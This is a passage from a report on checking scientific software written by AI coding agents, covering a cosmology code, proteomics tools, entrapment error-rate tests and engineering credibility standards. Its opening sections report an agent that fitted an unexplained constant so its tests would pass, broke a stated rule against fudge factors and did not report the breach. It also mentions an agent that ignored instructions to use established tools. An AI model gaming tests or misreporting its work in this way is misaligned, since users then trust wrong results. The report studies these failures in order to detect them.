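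The agent may not have needed the physics explanation. Nguyen did not test whether pointing it to the second branch without explaining why would have worked as well.

### The factor of 0.27

The two quadrupoles were still wrong by 1 to 2 per cent near the ripple. The agent traced the error to the leading term of the spectrum,

P = P_smooth + e^(−k²Σ²) (1 + k²Σ²) P_ripple,

where the bracket corrects for blurring that another part of the calculation already includes. It scaled this correction by a factor α and searched for the best value between 0 and 1. At 0.27, the worst error across all nine spectra fell below 1 per cent. The agent committed the change with every test passing.

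The tests were almost certain to pass, because the agent had chosen α to minimise the same errors that the tests measured. Nguyen's rule against fudge factors applied throughout, but the agent described α as a free parameter in an existing formula and didn't report it as a violation.

The paper gives two accounts of how the physicist exposed the constant. In one, the physicist asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether it came from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it had neither source. In the other, the exposure came from setting α to 0, which pushed the errors in the undistorted spectra above 1 per cent. Both may have happened, but the second check isn't conclusive alone, since removing a correct term also makes a program worse. The results at both ends of the range are more revealing:

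| Value of α | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The formula as it stood | Two quadrupoles wrong by 1 to 2% |
| 0.27 | The fitted value | All nine spectra within 1% |
| 0 | No correction | Undistorted spectra wrong by more than 1% |

If the rest of the formula was right, it should have worked with the correction multiplied by 1 if the correction belonged there, or by 0 if it didn't. When only a value in between works, something else in the formula is probably wrong.

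The leading term still used equal blurring in all directions. The solution was to move it inside the new average over angles and replace Σ² with Σ²(μ), so that it became

P(k, μ) = (b + fμ²)² {P_smooth + e^(−k²Σ²(μ)) [1 + k²Σ²(μ)] P_ripple}.

Here b measures how much more strongly galaxies cluster than matter does, and it equals 1 for matter itself. The change took three lines of code and replaced the faulty version, which had lasted 50 minutes. All nine spectra then passed without a fitted constant.

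The new formula also has a limiting case, like the pendulum's vanishing swing. If f is 0, galaxies' motions don't distort the map, Σ²(μ) equals Σ² in every direction, and the braces contain the old formula with α equal to 1. A constant fixed at 0.27 must therefore be wrong in that case.

A separate program for the same calculation supports the replacement. Kobayashi and Akitsu (2026), in *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum*, use the same direction-dependent blurring, taken from earlier published work, with no fitted constant. Their results differed from those of CLASS-PT by about 1 per cent when both programs included the blurring. They suggest that details of the method could explain this, such as how each program separates the ripple from the smooth part. A difference of that size is therefore not always a fault, but a wrong formula could also pass a test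 with a 1 per cent tolerance. Because CLAX-PT was meant to follow CLASS-PT's own method, its remaining error did need an explanation.

### Why tests at several points missed it

Nguyen argues that a constant fitted to one set of cosmological parameters will give wrong predictions for any other. The theory supports this, but the paper doesn't report how large the errors would have been. It also states that tests with other parameters had been active from the start but didn't catch the constant, and it doesn't explain why.

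There are at least two possible explanations. The agent may not have run those tests in the 50 minutes before the physicist intervened, or the other parameters may have been too close to the standard ones, like testing the pendulum at 25 and 35 degrees. The published accuracy figures don't show which is right, because they cover only the standard parameters at one redshift. At those settings, the final version's largest error was 0.31 per cent for the undistorted spectra, 0.89 per cent for the quadrupoles and 1.43 per cent for the hexadecapoles. The hexadecapole error is measured against the largest value in the spectrum because the values pass through zero.

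Even a test on held-out data can fail to reveal a wrong mechanism. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 runs in which agents experimented on simulated worlds and tried to work out the physical laws. One agent tested only mild conditions, in which the wrong law and the right one give the same results. Its law reproduced every held-out trajectory to within the noise, but the agent had identified the wrong force.

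### Finding constants that don't belong

Test values should extend to the edges of the range in which the software will be used, and the tester should vary each input separately. The tester should also check the pattern of errors as well as the number of passes. At 25, 30 and 35 degrees, the pendulum program's errors are about +0.5, 0 and −0.6 per cent. All three pass at a tolerance of 1 per cent, but the error crosses zero only at 30 degrees, which suggests that someone fitted a constant at that angle. A report of "passed" would not show this, so the test harness should save the errors.

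A reviewer can also test each fitted constant at its limits, usually 0 and 1, or whatever values turn its effect off and fully on. Nguyen recommends running this check automatically before an agent can commit a change. The physicist improvised the check on α, and it depended on somebody noticing the constant.

Somebody also has to ask where each constant comes from. A user can tell the agent to list every number in the code that isn't in the published equations and give a source for each. Some will be legitimate, since CLAX-PT has other free parameters that stand for specific physical effects, such as the influence of small scales that the theory can't calculate. Users fit these to their own data, whereas the agent had fixed α to match a test. The agent answered correctly as soon as the physicist asked whether α was in CLASS-PT, and a user who knows no cosmology could have asked the same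 question. Because agents can also defend wrong results fluently, as one did with the graphene reactor, the agent's answer should cite an equation or a line of code that the user can look up.

The last precaution is to stop when progress stalls. Nguyen suggests calling in a person after about five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have interrupted the agent around session 30 instead of session 56. Some limit is better than none, though this number comes from hindsight on one project.

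An agent can also stall when its code has the right structure. The rewrite of STAR stalled because several faults were masking one another. To tell these cases apart, a tester can ask whether any choice of constants would make the code correct. T₀ times a constant can't depend on the release angle, so no constant will make the pendulum program right. Similarly, no coefficients could make the blurring in the agent's first design depend on direction. A user can have the agent list the inputs that affect a result in the new program and in the reference, then check whether any are missing from the new program.

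### Did supervision matter more than the model?

Nguyen concludes that whether the agent's output could be trusted depended mainly on the design of the supervision rather than the capability of the model. One project can't establish this. Separating the two would require running the same project with weaker and stronger models, each with and without the supervision. Nguyen had one supervisor, didn't vary the supervision or compare models, and acknowledges that this is a single case. The physicist also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the study was unlikely to record an intervention that made things worse.

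The study gives stronger evidence that expertise helps than that the written rules do. The agent added a fudge factor despite a rule against it, and tests with other parameters didn't catch it. Another problem persisted for 33 sessions, although the change log accurately recorded the failures. Both problems ended when a person who knew the theory supplied an idea or asked a question. The tests against CLASS-PT did work well for the routine faults.

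There is also evidence that model capability matters a great deal. Sergey Feldman blames the models of the time for his failed first attempt to convert MHCflurry, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz writes in *Vibe physics* that Claude could do frontier research with the right prompts, which it could not do three months earlier, but that judging its accuracy still took expert knowledge.

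A related project shows how far an agent can get with much less supervision. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a solver that predicts the pattern of the Big Bang's afterglow. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, was not a specialist in such solvers and sometimes checked progress by phone. In a few days, the program's outputs agreed with the reference to within 1 per cent. The target was 0.1 per cent, which is how closely the field's two standard programs typically agree.

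The solver still didn't match the reference acceptably in every regime, and Mishra-Sharma doesn't consider it ready for production. The agent spent hours on faults that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly, and for a while it tested the solver at only one set of parameters. Light supervision quickly produced a useful prototype, but it also let the agent test so narrowly that a constant fitted to those parameters could have gone unnoticed.

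Experts have continued to supervise newer models closely. Between June and October 2026, Claude wrote essentially all of a major extension to galpy, a library for calculating the motions of stars in galaxies. Bovy (2026), in *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends*, describes six rules set before any code existed. One required results from the existing version to stay byte-for-byte identical unless Bovy approved an exception. Another required the existing tests to pass on the new backends with the same tolerances. Under these rules, an agent can't quietly loosen a test or change an old result. Lundstrum, who used Claude Opus and Fable models for particle physics, had to keep reminding Claude to use established tools because it tended to write its own versions despite instructions. Both projects succeeded, but neither shows what would have happened with less supervision.

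He and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They ran the same agent twice in the same simulated world, which contained three hidden kinds of particle. In one run, a panel showed the agent after every experiment how far its current law was from the data and which conditions it had covered, and the agent had to acknowledge these readings before continuing. Without the panel, the agent's errors stayed above 20 times the noise level, and its explanation scored 0.4 against a pass mark of 0.75. With the panel, the agent decided in the fourth round to test whether the particles responded differently to the force, instead of collecting more of the same data. Its errors fell to about twice the noise level, and its explanation scored 1.0.

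This supports Nguyen's view that the feedback around an agent matters. But it weakens the claim that a person has to supply the physical idea, because the panel contained no physics and the agent produced the explanation itself. With only one pair of runs, chance could account for some of the difference. CLAX-PT's agent also received its errors after every test but still didn't re-examine its design.

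A second agent may be able to do part of the supervisor's job. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of finite-element programs, describes a run in which a separate testing agent found failures that the coding agent had missed, kept its tests in place and sent back the results until the numbers were right. The configuration with Astra and Fable models had a pass^3 of 88.8 per cent. The study recommends that a tester work outside the coder's process and justify the expected results independently. A testing agent that took its expected values from the coder's output would have accepted 0.27.

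Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the CLAX-PT project with a newer model by early December 2026, although one would be fairly easy to run. Nguyen published the code, the change log and the commit history, so somebody could start a new agent from the version before the redesign. In some runs the agent could get only the general prompt, in others the physical idea, and in others a pointer to the other branch of CLASS-PT. The agents would need to work without internet access, and their training data would have to predate the published solution.

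## From prototype to tool in use: two proteomics projects

The physicist who supervised CLAX-PT could question the agent while it worked. People who download a finished program can't, so they depend on the tests its makers ran and on someone fixing the bugs found later. Two projects in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, differ greatly in both testing and maintenance.

Proteomics laboratories usually cut the proteins in a sample into short pieces called peptides. A mass spectrometer weighs the peptides, breaks them up and weighs the fragments. A search tool then compares these measurements with a database of peptides that the sample might contain, and reports the matches. Some of the matches are always false, because the data are noisy and a wrong peptide sometimes fits well. Search tools are therefore designed to keep the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings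 among those reported, below a set limit, usually 1 per cent. A second kind of program looks for differences in the finished table of protein amounts, for example between treated and untreated cells.

Jesse Meyer's vibe-coded app does the second job, and a tool from the MacCoss Lab at the University of Washington does the first.

| | Meyer's app | The MacCoss Lab's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A finished table of protein amounts | Data from the mass spectrometer |
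| Output | Proteins whose amounts differ between two conditions | Peptides found in the sample |
| Typical silent error | Reporting an unchanged protein as changed | Reporting an absent peptide as present |
| Suitable test | Simulated differences, or shuffled labels | Entrapment |
| People behind it | One experienced data analyst | A laboratory that has developed proteomics software since 2008 |

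### Four prompts for $1.96

*Rapid Development of Omics Data Analysis Applications through Vibe Coding* (Meyer, 2025) describes building the app on Replit, a website where an AI agent writes and runs programs. The first prompt set out the data format, the statistics and the plots, and the second reported an error that kept the plots from appearing. Together they cost $1.09. A third prompt added a filter for poor samples ($0.38), and a fourth made the plots fit for publication ($0.49). The result was about 1,400 lines of Python, produced in less than ten minutes with no handwritten code.

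Meyer told Strachan that he had programmed in R since he was an undergraduate and had published computational papers by the mid-2010s. The first prompt shows this experience, because it names two statistical tests, a correction for testing many proteins at once, and a method for filling in missing values. Somebody who asked only for "the proteins that differ" would have left those choices to the agent.

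For comparison, Meyer's group had recently spent about two years on PSCS, a platform for single-cell data. But unlike the new app, PSCS had been validated and was publishable. A fairer baseline is Meyer's estimate that an equivalent prototype would take weeks or months to write by hand.

Meyer tested the app on real data from two of his group's earlier papers. In the first dataset, from a study of antibiotics, the app showed that seven samples contained far fewer proteins than the rest. Meyer found in the original analysis code that his group had excluded the same seven by hand. He then asked the agent for a filter and used it to keep only samples with at least 90 per cent of the average number of proteins. The filtered plots closely resembled the published ones. This was a useful check, but the dataset was no longer held-out data, since Meyer had changed the program to suit it. The second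 dataset, from single muscle fibres, is better evidence because he uploaded the table and got a close match directly.

Both checks compared pictures, mainly a volcano plot, which shows how much each protein changed and how strong the evidence is. Two such plots can look the same even when many of the underlying numbers differ slightly, as they would if the code used a z-test instead of a t-test on large groups. Checking every protein's p-value against the original analysis, within a fixed tolerance, would have been a much stricter test and taken little extra work.

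Two datasets also cover few of the ways people might use the app. For example, it offers the Wilcoxon test, which uses only the order of the values. With three samples in each condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the two conditions. Even if every treated value is higher than every untreated one, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, and correcting for multiple tests cannot lower it. Anyone who chose this test with so few samples would find no significant proteins, however strong the effect, and a working tool would have to warn them.

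Filling in missing values can cause the opposite error. Suppose each condition has six samples and the instrument detected a protein in only three of each. A program that fills the gaps and then runs a t-test treats 12 numbers as measurements when only six are. The threshold for significance falls from 2.78 standard errors to 2.23, and the standard error usually shrinks too, because the invented values lie close to the real ones. Many proteomics researchers fill in values before testing, so an agent that does it hasn't made a coding mistake, but the user has to decide whether the method is scientifically appropriate for the experiment.

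### A prototype or a platform

In May 2026 Julian, whose own engineers develop a software product, objected to calling the app "fully functional". He called it a prototype because it starts from data that other programs have processed. It doesn't read raw instrument files, identify peptides, work out which proteins they came from or correct for differences between batches of samples. He also pointed out that nobody had compared it with established platforms, tried it across several laboratories or studied how people use it.

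Julian describes a test on 1,000 simulated proteins whose true differences were known. The test compared processed values for only the ten rows that the app exported by default. If a fault affected 5 per cent of rows at random, a check of ten rows would miss it about 60 per cent of the time. Julian adds that a simulated dataset does not test the app on real experimental data. The October 2025 preprint does report the two re-analyses of real data, but both datasets came from Meyer's group and he judged the match by eye.

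Meyer and Julian disagree less than the headlines suggest. Meyer calls the app a proof of concept that isn't meant to replace validated platforms, and he wants vibe-coded tools to come with automated tests and comparisons against benchmark data. He told Strachan that the advantage of mature software now lies in validation and reliability rather than in the code. He defends short-lived software for a single question, which nobody would have built when it took months. But Julian is right about the label, because the preprint also says that Meyer constructed and validated a "functional, reproducible proteomics analysis platform", and readers who remember that phrase will expect more than the tests support.

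Meyer's rule is that people who can't program should build only what they can verify. A simple way to check an app like his, without simulated data, is to take 12 samples from the same condition, label six of them "treated" at random, and run the analysis. No real difference exists, so every protein it reports as changed is a false finding. With the usual 5 per cent limit on false discoveries, the analysis should report one or more proteins in roughly one random split in 20. If it does so in most splits, something is wrong with the statistics or the samples. Repeating the check with missing values left unfilled would show whether the filling is the cause.

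### A search tool from a specialist laboratory

The second project deals with the harder stage. *Vibe Coding Moves Beyond the Proteomics Prototype* (Strachan, September 2026) reports that the MacCoss Lab used Claude to build and validate an open-source search tool for data-independent acquisition (DIA) data. In DIA, the mass spectrometer breaks up all the peptides within a range of masses at once, so each measurement mixes fragments from many peptides. The older approach, data-dependent acquisition, picks out peptides one at a time. DIA misses fewer peptides, but it is hard to tell which fragments belong together, and the result can easily be plausible but wrong.

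The laboratory had far more relevant experience than most vibe coders. It maintains Skyline, a 700,000-line program for detecting and measuring proteins that has been in development since 2008. Its head, Michael MacCoss, co-wrote the most careful study of how to test search tools. Anthropic's *Onboarding Claude Code like a new developer* (2026) describes how Brendan MacLean, Skyline's principal developer, prepared Claude Code to work on Skyline with the methods the laboratory uses for new programmers. The laboratory belongs to Anthropic's Claude for Open Source programme and MacLean is a Claude Developer Ambassador, so neither is a disinterested judge of the model.

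That background makes a sound tool more likely, but it can't replace test results, and "validated" can refer to tests of very different strength. Validating a search tool could mean checking that it matches an established program, recovers known peptides from a prepared mixture, or has the error rate it reports. The error rate check matters most to users, because every later analysis treats the reported peptides as real.

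### Planting peptides that cannot be there

Search tools estimate their error rates with decoys, which are shuffled or reversed versions of real peptides. The tool searches the real and decoy peptides together. No decoy is in the sample, so the number of decoys that score well shows roughly how many of the other matches are false. However, the decoys are labeled in the software, and most pipelines use them to train a classifier that re-ranks the matches. This training can make the error estimate too low.

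An entrapment test is an independent check on that estimate. The tester adds further false entries to the database, such as proteins from a species that isn't in the sample, without telling the tool which they are. After the search, the tester counts how many of them it reported. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, worked out what the count implies. Let N_E be the number of entrapment findings, N_T the number of findings from the original database, and r the size of the entrapment database divided by the size of the original. An upper estimate of the share of false findings is

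N_E (1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E).

Suppose the two databases are equal in size, so that r is 1, and a tool reports 10,000 findings, of which 60 are entrapment entries. A false match is about as likely to land on an original entry as on an entrapment entry, so there should be about 60 more false findings among the original entries, where they can't be told apart from correct ones. The total is then about 120 false findings in 10,000, or 1.2 per cent.

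An estimate of 1.2 per cent doesn't yet show that a tool claiming an error rate of 1 per cent has failed, because the formula tends to overestimate. A lower estimate, N_E / (N_T + N_E), counts only the findings that are certainly false, and here it is 0.6 per cent. A tool passes if the upper estimate is below the claimed rate and fails if the lower estimate is above it, so this result is inconclusive.

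| Entrapment findings in 10,000 | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Verdict on a claimed 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.8% | Evidence that the claim holds |
| 60 | 0.6% | 1.2% | Inconclusive |
| 120 | 1.2% | 2.4% | Evidence that the claim is false |

Wen and colleagues tentatively count an inconclusive result against the tool, because its developer has to show that it controls errors. A count of 60 typically varies by about 8 by chance, so another set of entrapment entries could easily have given 50 or 70. Testers should therefore use large datasets or average over several entrapment sets.

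A more precise version of the test may give a clear answer. The tester pairs every original peptide with its shuffled copy and compares their scores. The estimate starts from the 60 entrapment findings, then adds one for each whose original peptide scored below the cut-off and two for each whose original peptide passed the cut-off but scored lower than the shuffled copy. If there were 30 of the first kind and 2 of the second, the total would be 60 + 30 + 4 = 94, or 0.94 per cent, and the tool would pass.

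To check these estimates, Wen and colleagues used a laboratory mixture of 18 known proteins and a database with 636 castor-bean peptides for every peptide from the mixture. Any castor-bean peptide the search reported had to be an error, so they could count the errors directly. Both upper estimates agreed closely with this count.

Developers often use the wrong formula. Of 17 published studies that Wen and colleagues examined, only three used entrapment in a way that could show a tool controlled its errors. Some of the others relied on the lower estimate, which can only show that a tool failed to. Several used (N_E / r) / N_T, which usually comes out too low and can't support either conclusion. In the example both formulas give 0.6 per cent, so a developer could present an inconclusive result as a comfortable pass. Readers given an entrapment figure should ask for N_E, N_T and r and redo the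 calculation.

*ProjDIA*, a July 2026 paper on another DIA method, reports both the observed share of entrapment findings and the upper estimate. For human cells, its entrapment entries came from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. Testers who take entrapment entries from other species have to remove peptides that also occur in the sample's species, since finding one would not be an error.

Neither project can rely on older software to establish its error rate. Wen and colleagues tested three popular DIA tools (DIA-NN, Spectronaut and EncyclopeDIA) and found that none consistently kept its error rate below the stated limit for peptides. The tools did worse on whole proteins, and worst on single-cell data. A new search tool that reported exactly the same peptides as DIA-NN would therefore also report DIA-NN's false findings.

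Poor error control also makes the number of findings a bad measure of quality. Suppose one tool reports 10,000 peptides with a true error rate of 1 per cent, and a rival reports 10,400 with an error rate of 5 per cent. The rival reports 4 per cent more peptides, but only 9,880 of them are real, compared with 9,900 for the first tool. An agent told to increase the number of peptides found could do so by accepting more false ones.

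Meyer's app has not had an entrapment test and doesn't need one, because it doesn't identify peptides. However, errors from the search tool that produced its input carry over into its results, and shuffling the labels would not reveal them. Prospective users of the MacCoss Lab's tool should first look for an entrapment result that includes the upper estimate and covers several kinds of data. They can also run the test themselves, since it requires only control over the database and access to the output.

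Specialists are trying to give agents this kind of knowledge in advance. Palmblad, Ragland and Neely propose GROUNDING.md in *Agentic AI-Assisted Coding Offers a Unique Opportunity to Instill Epistemic Grounding*. It is a file of rules for a whole field, which the field's community would maintain and agents would read before writing code. Some of the rules in their example, which covers proteomics, would be hard constraints that no project may override. Such a file could help a biologist who has never heard of entrapment. But CLAX-PT's agent broke a written rule against fudge factors without noticing, so the rules also need tests to catch violations.

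### Who looks after it

A test result applies to the version tested, and an app's behavior can change even when nobody edits its code. Meyer's app depends on libraries such as Streamlit for the interface, Plotly for the plots and scikit-learn for filling in missing values. If an update to one of them changes a default setting, the app may crash or give different results without warning.

This creates a lot of maintenance work. NumPy, the library that most scientific Python code uses for arithmetic, released 12 versions in 2025, and its developers accepted 326 changes labelled as maintenance, nearly one a day. Li and colleagues estimate that if agents saved two hours on each change, the project would save about 650 hours a year. They assume the two-hour saving, and also assume that agents would not shorten review or testing.

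Agents can do some of this work. cyvcf2, a library for reading files of genetic variants, had become hard to build, test and release after ten years of changes to Python and its packaging systems. Brent Pedersen used agents to modernise the process without touching the code that reads the files, and the project accepted the changes. The risk was low because a broken build is easy to notice.

To avoid much of the maintenance a program needs over the years, Meyer has suggested that developers publish a "blueprint", a precise description of the inputs, steps and checks, and that each user have a current model generate the program afresh. He told Strachan that his group is already moving in this direction. This could suit small tools, and it would remove the problem of ageing libraries. But every regenerated program is new code that nobody has tested. Two laboratories with the same blueprint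 could get programs that treat missing values differently, and neither would know unless the checks covered that case. The blueprint would need a test harness and reference data at least as good as those of an ordinary program, and somebody would have to maintain them.

When agents make it easy to copy programs that many laboratories share, long-term support for the copies becomes a further problem. The RNA aligner STAR no longer had an active developer, so the contributors who rewrote it as rustar-aligner gave the new program to the scverse community, and nf-core took on testing it within its pipeline, to keep support from depending on one person. Rustar-aligner's agreement with STAR was easier to establish than its long-term support, because anyone can measure agreement in an afternoon, but it takes years to find out whether a community will keep answering bug reports.

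FastQC checks the quality of raw sequencing data. Developers used agents to rewrite it in Rust, and the new version ran three times as fast. They then moved several of the improvements into the original Java program, which also became three times as fast. So the gain didn't depend on the change of language, and most users had no reason to switch. They kept the program they already cited and trusted, and its history of bug reports stayed in one place.

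When a program's maintainer is still active, this second route is usually better for users. Li and colleagues, a group that includes Heng Li, who developed the widely used aligners BWA and minimap2, warn that easy rewrites could divide users among similar programs until no version gets enough scrutiny to be safe. Suppose a fault affects one user in 50. If 200 people use the same program, the chance that none of them encounters the fault is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. If they are spread evenly over five rewrites, each has 40 users, and the chance that no user of a given rewrite encounters such a fault is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. Each rewrite will also have faults of its own.

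Li and colleagues advise contacting the maintainers well before a rewrite is ready, to settle who will handle bug reports, licensing, credit and compatibility with older versions. Sometimes a tool's owners do the rewrite themselves, so no such agreement is needed. Rob Patro used AI to move piscem, a program for mapping sequencing reads, from C++ to Rust in under four days, and Fulcrum Genomics rewrote its toolkit fgbio as fgumi, which runs 25 times faster.

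### The rewrites.bio principles

Both examples appear in Ewels (2026), in *rewrites.bio*, which proposes rules for everybody else. Ewels published them in April 2026, the day after RustQC's first release, and asked other developers to comment and contribute. They come under four headings:

- **Philosophy.** Credit the original authors prominently, reproduce their output exactly, and say openly which parts an AI wrote and how anyone checked them.
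- **Planning.** Reconsider the program's structure instead of translating line by line, and compare the output with the original at every step.
- **Building.** Benchmark on real data, publish the commands and hardware, name the version compared, and cover fewer features correctly rather than all of them badly. An unsupported feature should stop with an error that points to the original tool.
- **Stewardship.** Maintain what you publish, repeat the comparison when the original changes, keep the file formats compatible so that users can switch back, and make the code open source if possible.

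Exact output matters because a rewrite that changes the results can't inherit the original's record of validation. It is also hard to achieve, and RustQC's own output is only nearly identical to that of some of the tools it replaces. For DIA search, exact agreement would be the wrong goal, given how the established tools did on entrapment tests. The principles are meant for rewrites of methods that people have good reason to trust.

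Nobody enforces these rules, but users can apply them when choosing between programs. HelixForge would not satisfy the last rule, because it replaces an open-source tool with a proprietary one. For a small laboratory, the promise to maintain the program is probably the most important, and the hardest to judge on the day of release. A second maintainer and a record of answered bug reports are better signs of continued maintenance than the promise itself.

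Rewriting a program also tends to uncover faults in the original, as happened when rustar-aligner found better positions than STAR for four pairs of yeast reads. Ewels wants developers to report such faults, but only after reproducing them by hand with the original program and clean data, and never with a test case that an AI made up. Most open-source maintainers are volunteers, and many already receive more false AI-generated bug reports than they can handle.

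## How much evidence to require before relying on a tool

Nobody can run every check that might expose a fault, so a user must eventually stop testing and either rely on the program or reject it. Engineers faced this problem with simulations long before AI wrote any, and their standards require more evidence the more a program influences a decision and the more harm a wrong decision would do. For example, a program that picks which of ten designs to test in a laboratory needs less evidence than one that replaces the laboratory test.

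### What the engineering standards ask for

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) built its V&V 40 standard for medical devices on this principle. The current edition is *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), although ASME (2026) now calls the standard VVUQ 40. It splits the risk of using a model into two factors. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is the harm a wrong answer could cause.

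The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extends this approach in its final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance covers models built from physics or other known mechanisms, and leaves out those that only learn from data. That distinction depends on how the model works, so a program that solves the equations for stress appears to fall within the scope even if an AI wrote it. In an FDA webinar of the same title (2024), Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at the agency, went through the guidance's nine steps:

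1. State the question about the real world, such as whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load.
2. State what the model will calculate and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the risk from model influence and decision consequence.
4. Choose which kinds of evidence to collect.
5. Decide how rigorous each kind should be.
6. Explain why the planned evidence would be enough.
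7. Collect it.
8. Judge whether the results support using the model for this purpose.
9. Write a report.

Decision consequence is how likely and how severe the harm would be if the manufacturer answered the question wrongly, for whatever reason. It does not depend on the quality of the model. Influence is high if the simulation is the only evidence, and lower if animal or laboratory tests also bear on the question. The risk then guides the fifth step. For example, a manufacturer can compare a model with measurements on one sample, several samples or a statistically meaningful number, and a medium risk could justify using several.

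FDA recommends evidence that the code is correct, evidence of how large the numerical error is, and evidence from the real world. It sets no general pass mark, so manufacturers have to argue that their evidence is enough. They can show the agency their plan after the sixth step, before they have any results. Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team at FDA, told a listener that a simulation could in theory be the only evidence for a device in the highest risk class, but that this would be difficult in practice.

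ASME's worked example, *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), uses the model for a narrower purpose. The model identifies which size of tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shinbone, is most likely to fail. Engineers then put that size through a fatigue test. A mistake could still do harm, because the engineers might test a stronger size instead of the weakest. An open-access handbook led by the ASME subcommittee behind V&V 40 has more examples. According to SimuTech Group (2026), it has more than 20 chapters, including one on blood pumps that SimuTech engineers co-wrote.

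NASA combines the same two factors to rate how critical a model is. The current version of its standard, NASA-STD-7009B, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements, and a companion handbook (NASA, 2026) gives guidance on meeting them. Under the standard, the capability assessment covers whether the model can represent the real system, based on the data behind it, its verification and validation, and technical review. A separate results assessment covers whether a particular set of results deserves trust, based on the inputs, the uncertainty and whether small changes in the inputs would greatly change the answer. Scores run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, according to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*.

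Many of NASA's requirements are about keeping records. They don't oblige a team to carry out an activity, but the team has to record whether it did and give a reason for any requirement it doesn't meet. Teams could usefully apply this rule to vibe-coded software. A team may be uncomfortable recording that nobody has read the solver, but a decision-maker needs to know it.

### Minimum evidence for four uses

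None of these documents sets a minimum for a private plot or a published analysis, so the table applies their principle to four uses. Italics mark what FDA or NASA asks for. Everything else, including all of the first three rows, is an inference.

| Use | Minimum evidence | Who produces it | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private exploratory plot | One case with a known answer and one change of input with a known effect | The user | Nothing while the plot stays private; "unchecked" if anyone else sees it |
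| Analysis behind a published result | Agreement with an oracle on the published cases, within a tolerance smaller than the claimed effect | The authors, plus a colleague who repeats the analysis from the archived files | Code, data, tolerance, AI tools used and what people checked |
| Tool released to others | Tests across the stated range of use, including input the program should refuse | The developers, plus at least one outside user | All of the above, the range of use, known faults and the version tested |
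| Software that informs a medical or safety decision | *Correct code, an estimate of numerical error and a comparison with the real world, with rigour matched to the risk*; a qualified person's reading of the code | *The manufacturer or project team*, plus testers who did not build the program | *The intended use, the evidence, its limitations and reasons for any unmet requirement*; the AI's role |

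The last row requires someone to read the code, which rules out strict vibe coding. That requirement is worthwhile because a program can pass its tests for the wrong reason, as CLAX-PT did with its fitted constant.

The same program needs different evidence for different uses. A private plot can end up on a slide, then in a design review, without anyone deciding that it is now evidence. Whoever moves it to a new use should first check the row for that use.

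### One bracket, four uses

Suppose an engineer has an agent write a finite-element program that calculates the stress in metal brackets. The simplest bracket is a flat strip fixed to a wall, with a load F at its free end. At a distance x from the load, the stress at the surface is

σ = 6Fx/(bh²),

where b is the width and h the thickness. Take a steel strip 100 millimetres long, 30 wide and 6 thick, carrying 200 newtons, the weight of about 20 kilograms. The formula gives 56 megapascals halfway along and 111 at the wall.

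**A private plot.** The engineer wants to know which thicknesses are worth sketching. They compare the program's stress halfway along the strip with the formula's, because the fixing disturbs the stress close to the wall. If the agent had swapped width and thickness, the program would give 11 megapascals, which is believable but makes the strip look five times as strong as it is. Doubling the thickness would also expose the swap, because the stress would halve instead of falling to a quarter. These two checks are enough when the worst outcome is a wasted sketch.

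For **a published result**, the plain strip is too easy a test. Suppose a paper reports that a larger radius at a bracket's inner corner lowers the peak stress by 12 per cent. Its authors should check both shapes with an established finite-element program. If each peak may be wrong by 2 per cent, the true reduction is between about 8 and 16 per cent, so the finding holds. If each may be wrong by 7 per cent, there might be no reduction.

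Agreement with the established program isn't enough if one of the corners is perfectly sharp. The stress at such a corner is infinite in the usual elastic theory, so the calculated peak keeps rising as the grid gets finer. Two correct programs could agree closely on the same grid, but the authors could still get almost any reduction they liked by choosing another grid. They therefore also need to repeat the calculation on finer grids, which is the kind of check the FDA means by an estimate of numerical error.

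A released tool has to handle brackets its developers didn't anticipate. If a user enters 600 newtons for the plain strip, the formula gives 333 megapascals at the wall. Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250 megapascals, so the elastic calculation no longer describes the bracket and the program should stop with an error. It should also require units. If a user types 200 but means pounds of force, the intended load is 890 newtons, not 200. NASA's 2024 revision made recording units a requirement instead of a recommendation.

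A small failure rate also produces more errors once a tool is released. If 500 people each calculate 20 brackets, a program that is wrong once in 1,000 times will give about ten wrong answers, and the developers won't know who received them. Several thousand random comparisons with an established program would be a reasonable minimum, since they can be automated.

Now suppose a supplier wants the strip to hold a monitor over hospital beds, which makes relying on the program a safety decision. The strip must carry 200 newtons through ten years of daily adjustment without cracking. If the supplier's limit for repeated loading is 125 megapascals, the program's calculated stress of 111 megapascals looks safe. But strain gauges, which measure how much the metal stretches, then show stresses up to 15 per cent higher than the program's on several real brackets, perhaps because the bolt holes concentrate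 the stress. The real stress could therefore be about 128 megapascals, which is over the limit.

For a strip 8 millimetres thick, the program predicts 62.5 megapascals, and adding 15 per cent raises this only to 72. The same error is therefore acceptable for the thick strip but not for the thin one. This is why a manufacturer should compare predictions with the safety limit, as Pathmanathan suggested, instead of asking whether the program is accurate in general.

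The supplier could also test every new design in a loading machine and use the program only to choose the first thickness to try. A failure would be as serious as before, but the program would have much less influence on the decision. For a cheap object like a bracket, testing each design is often easier than collecting enough evidence about the software.

### What journals and projects now require

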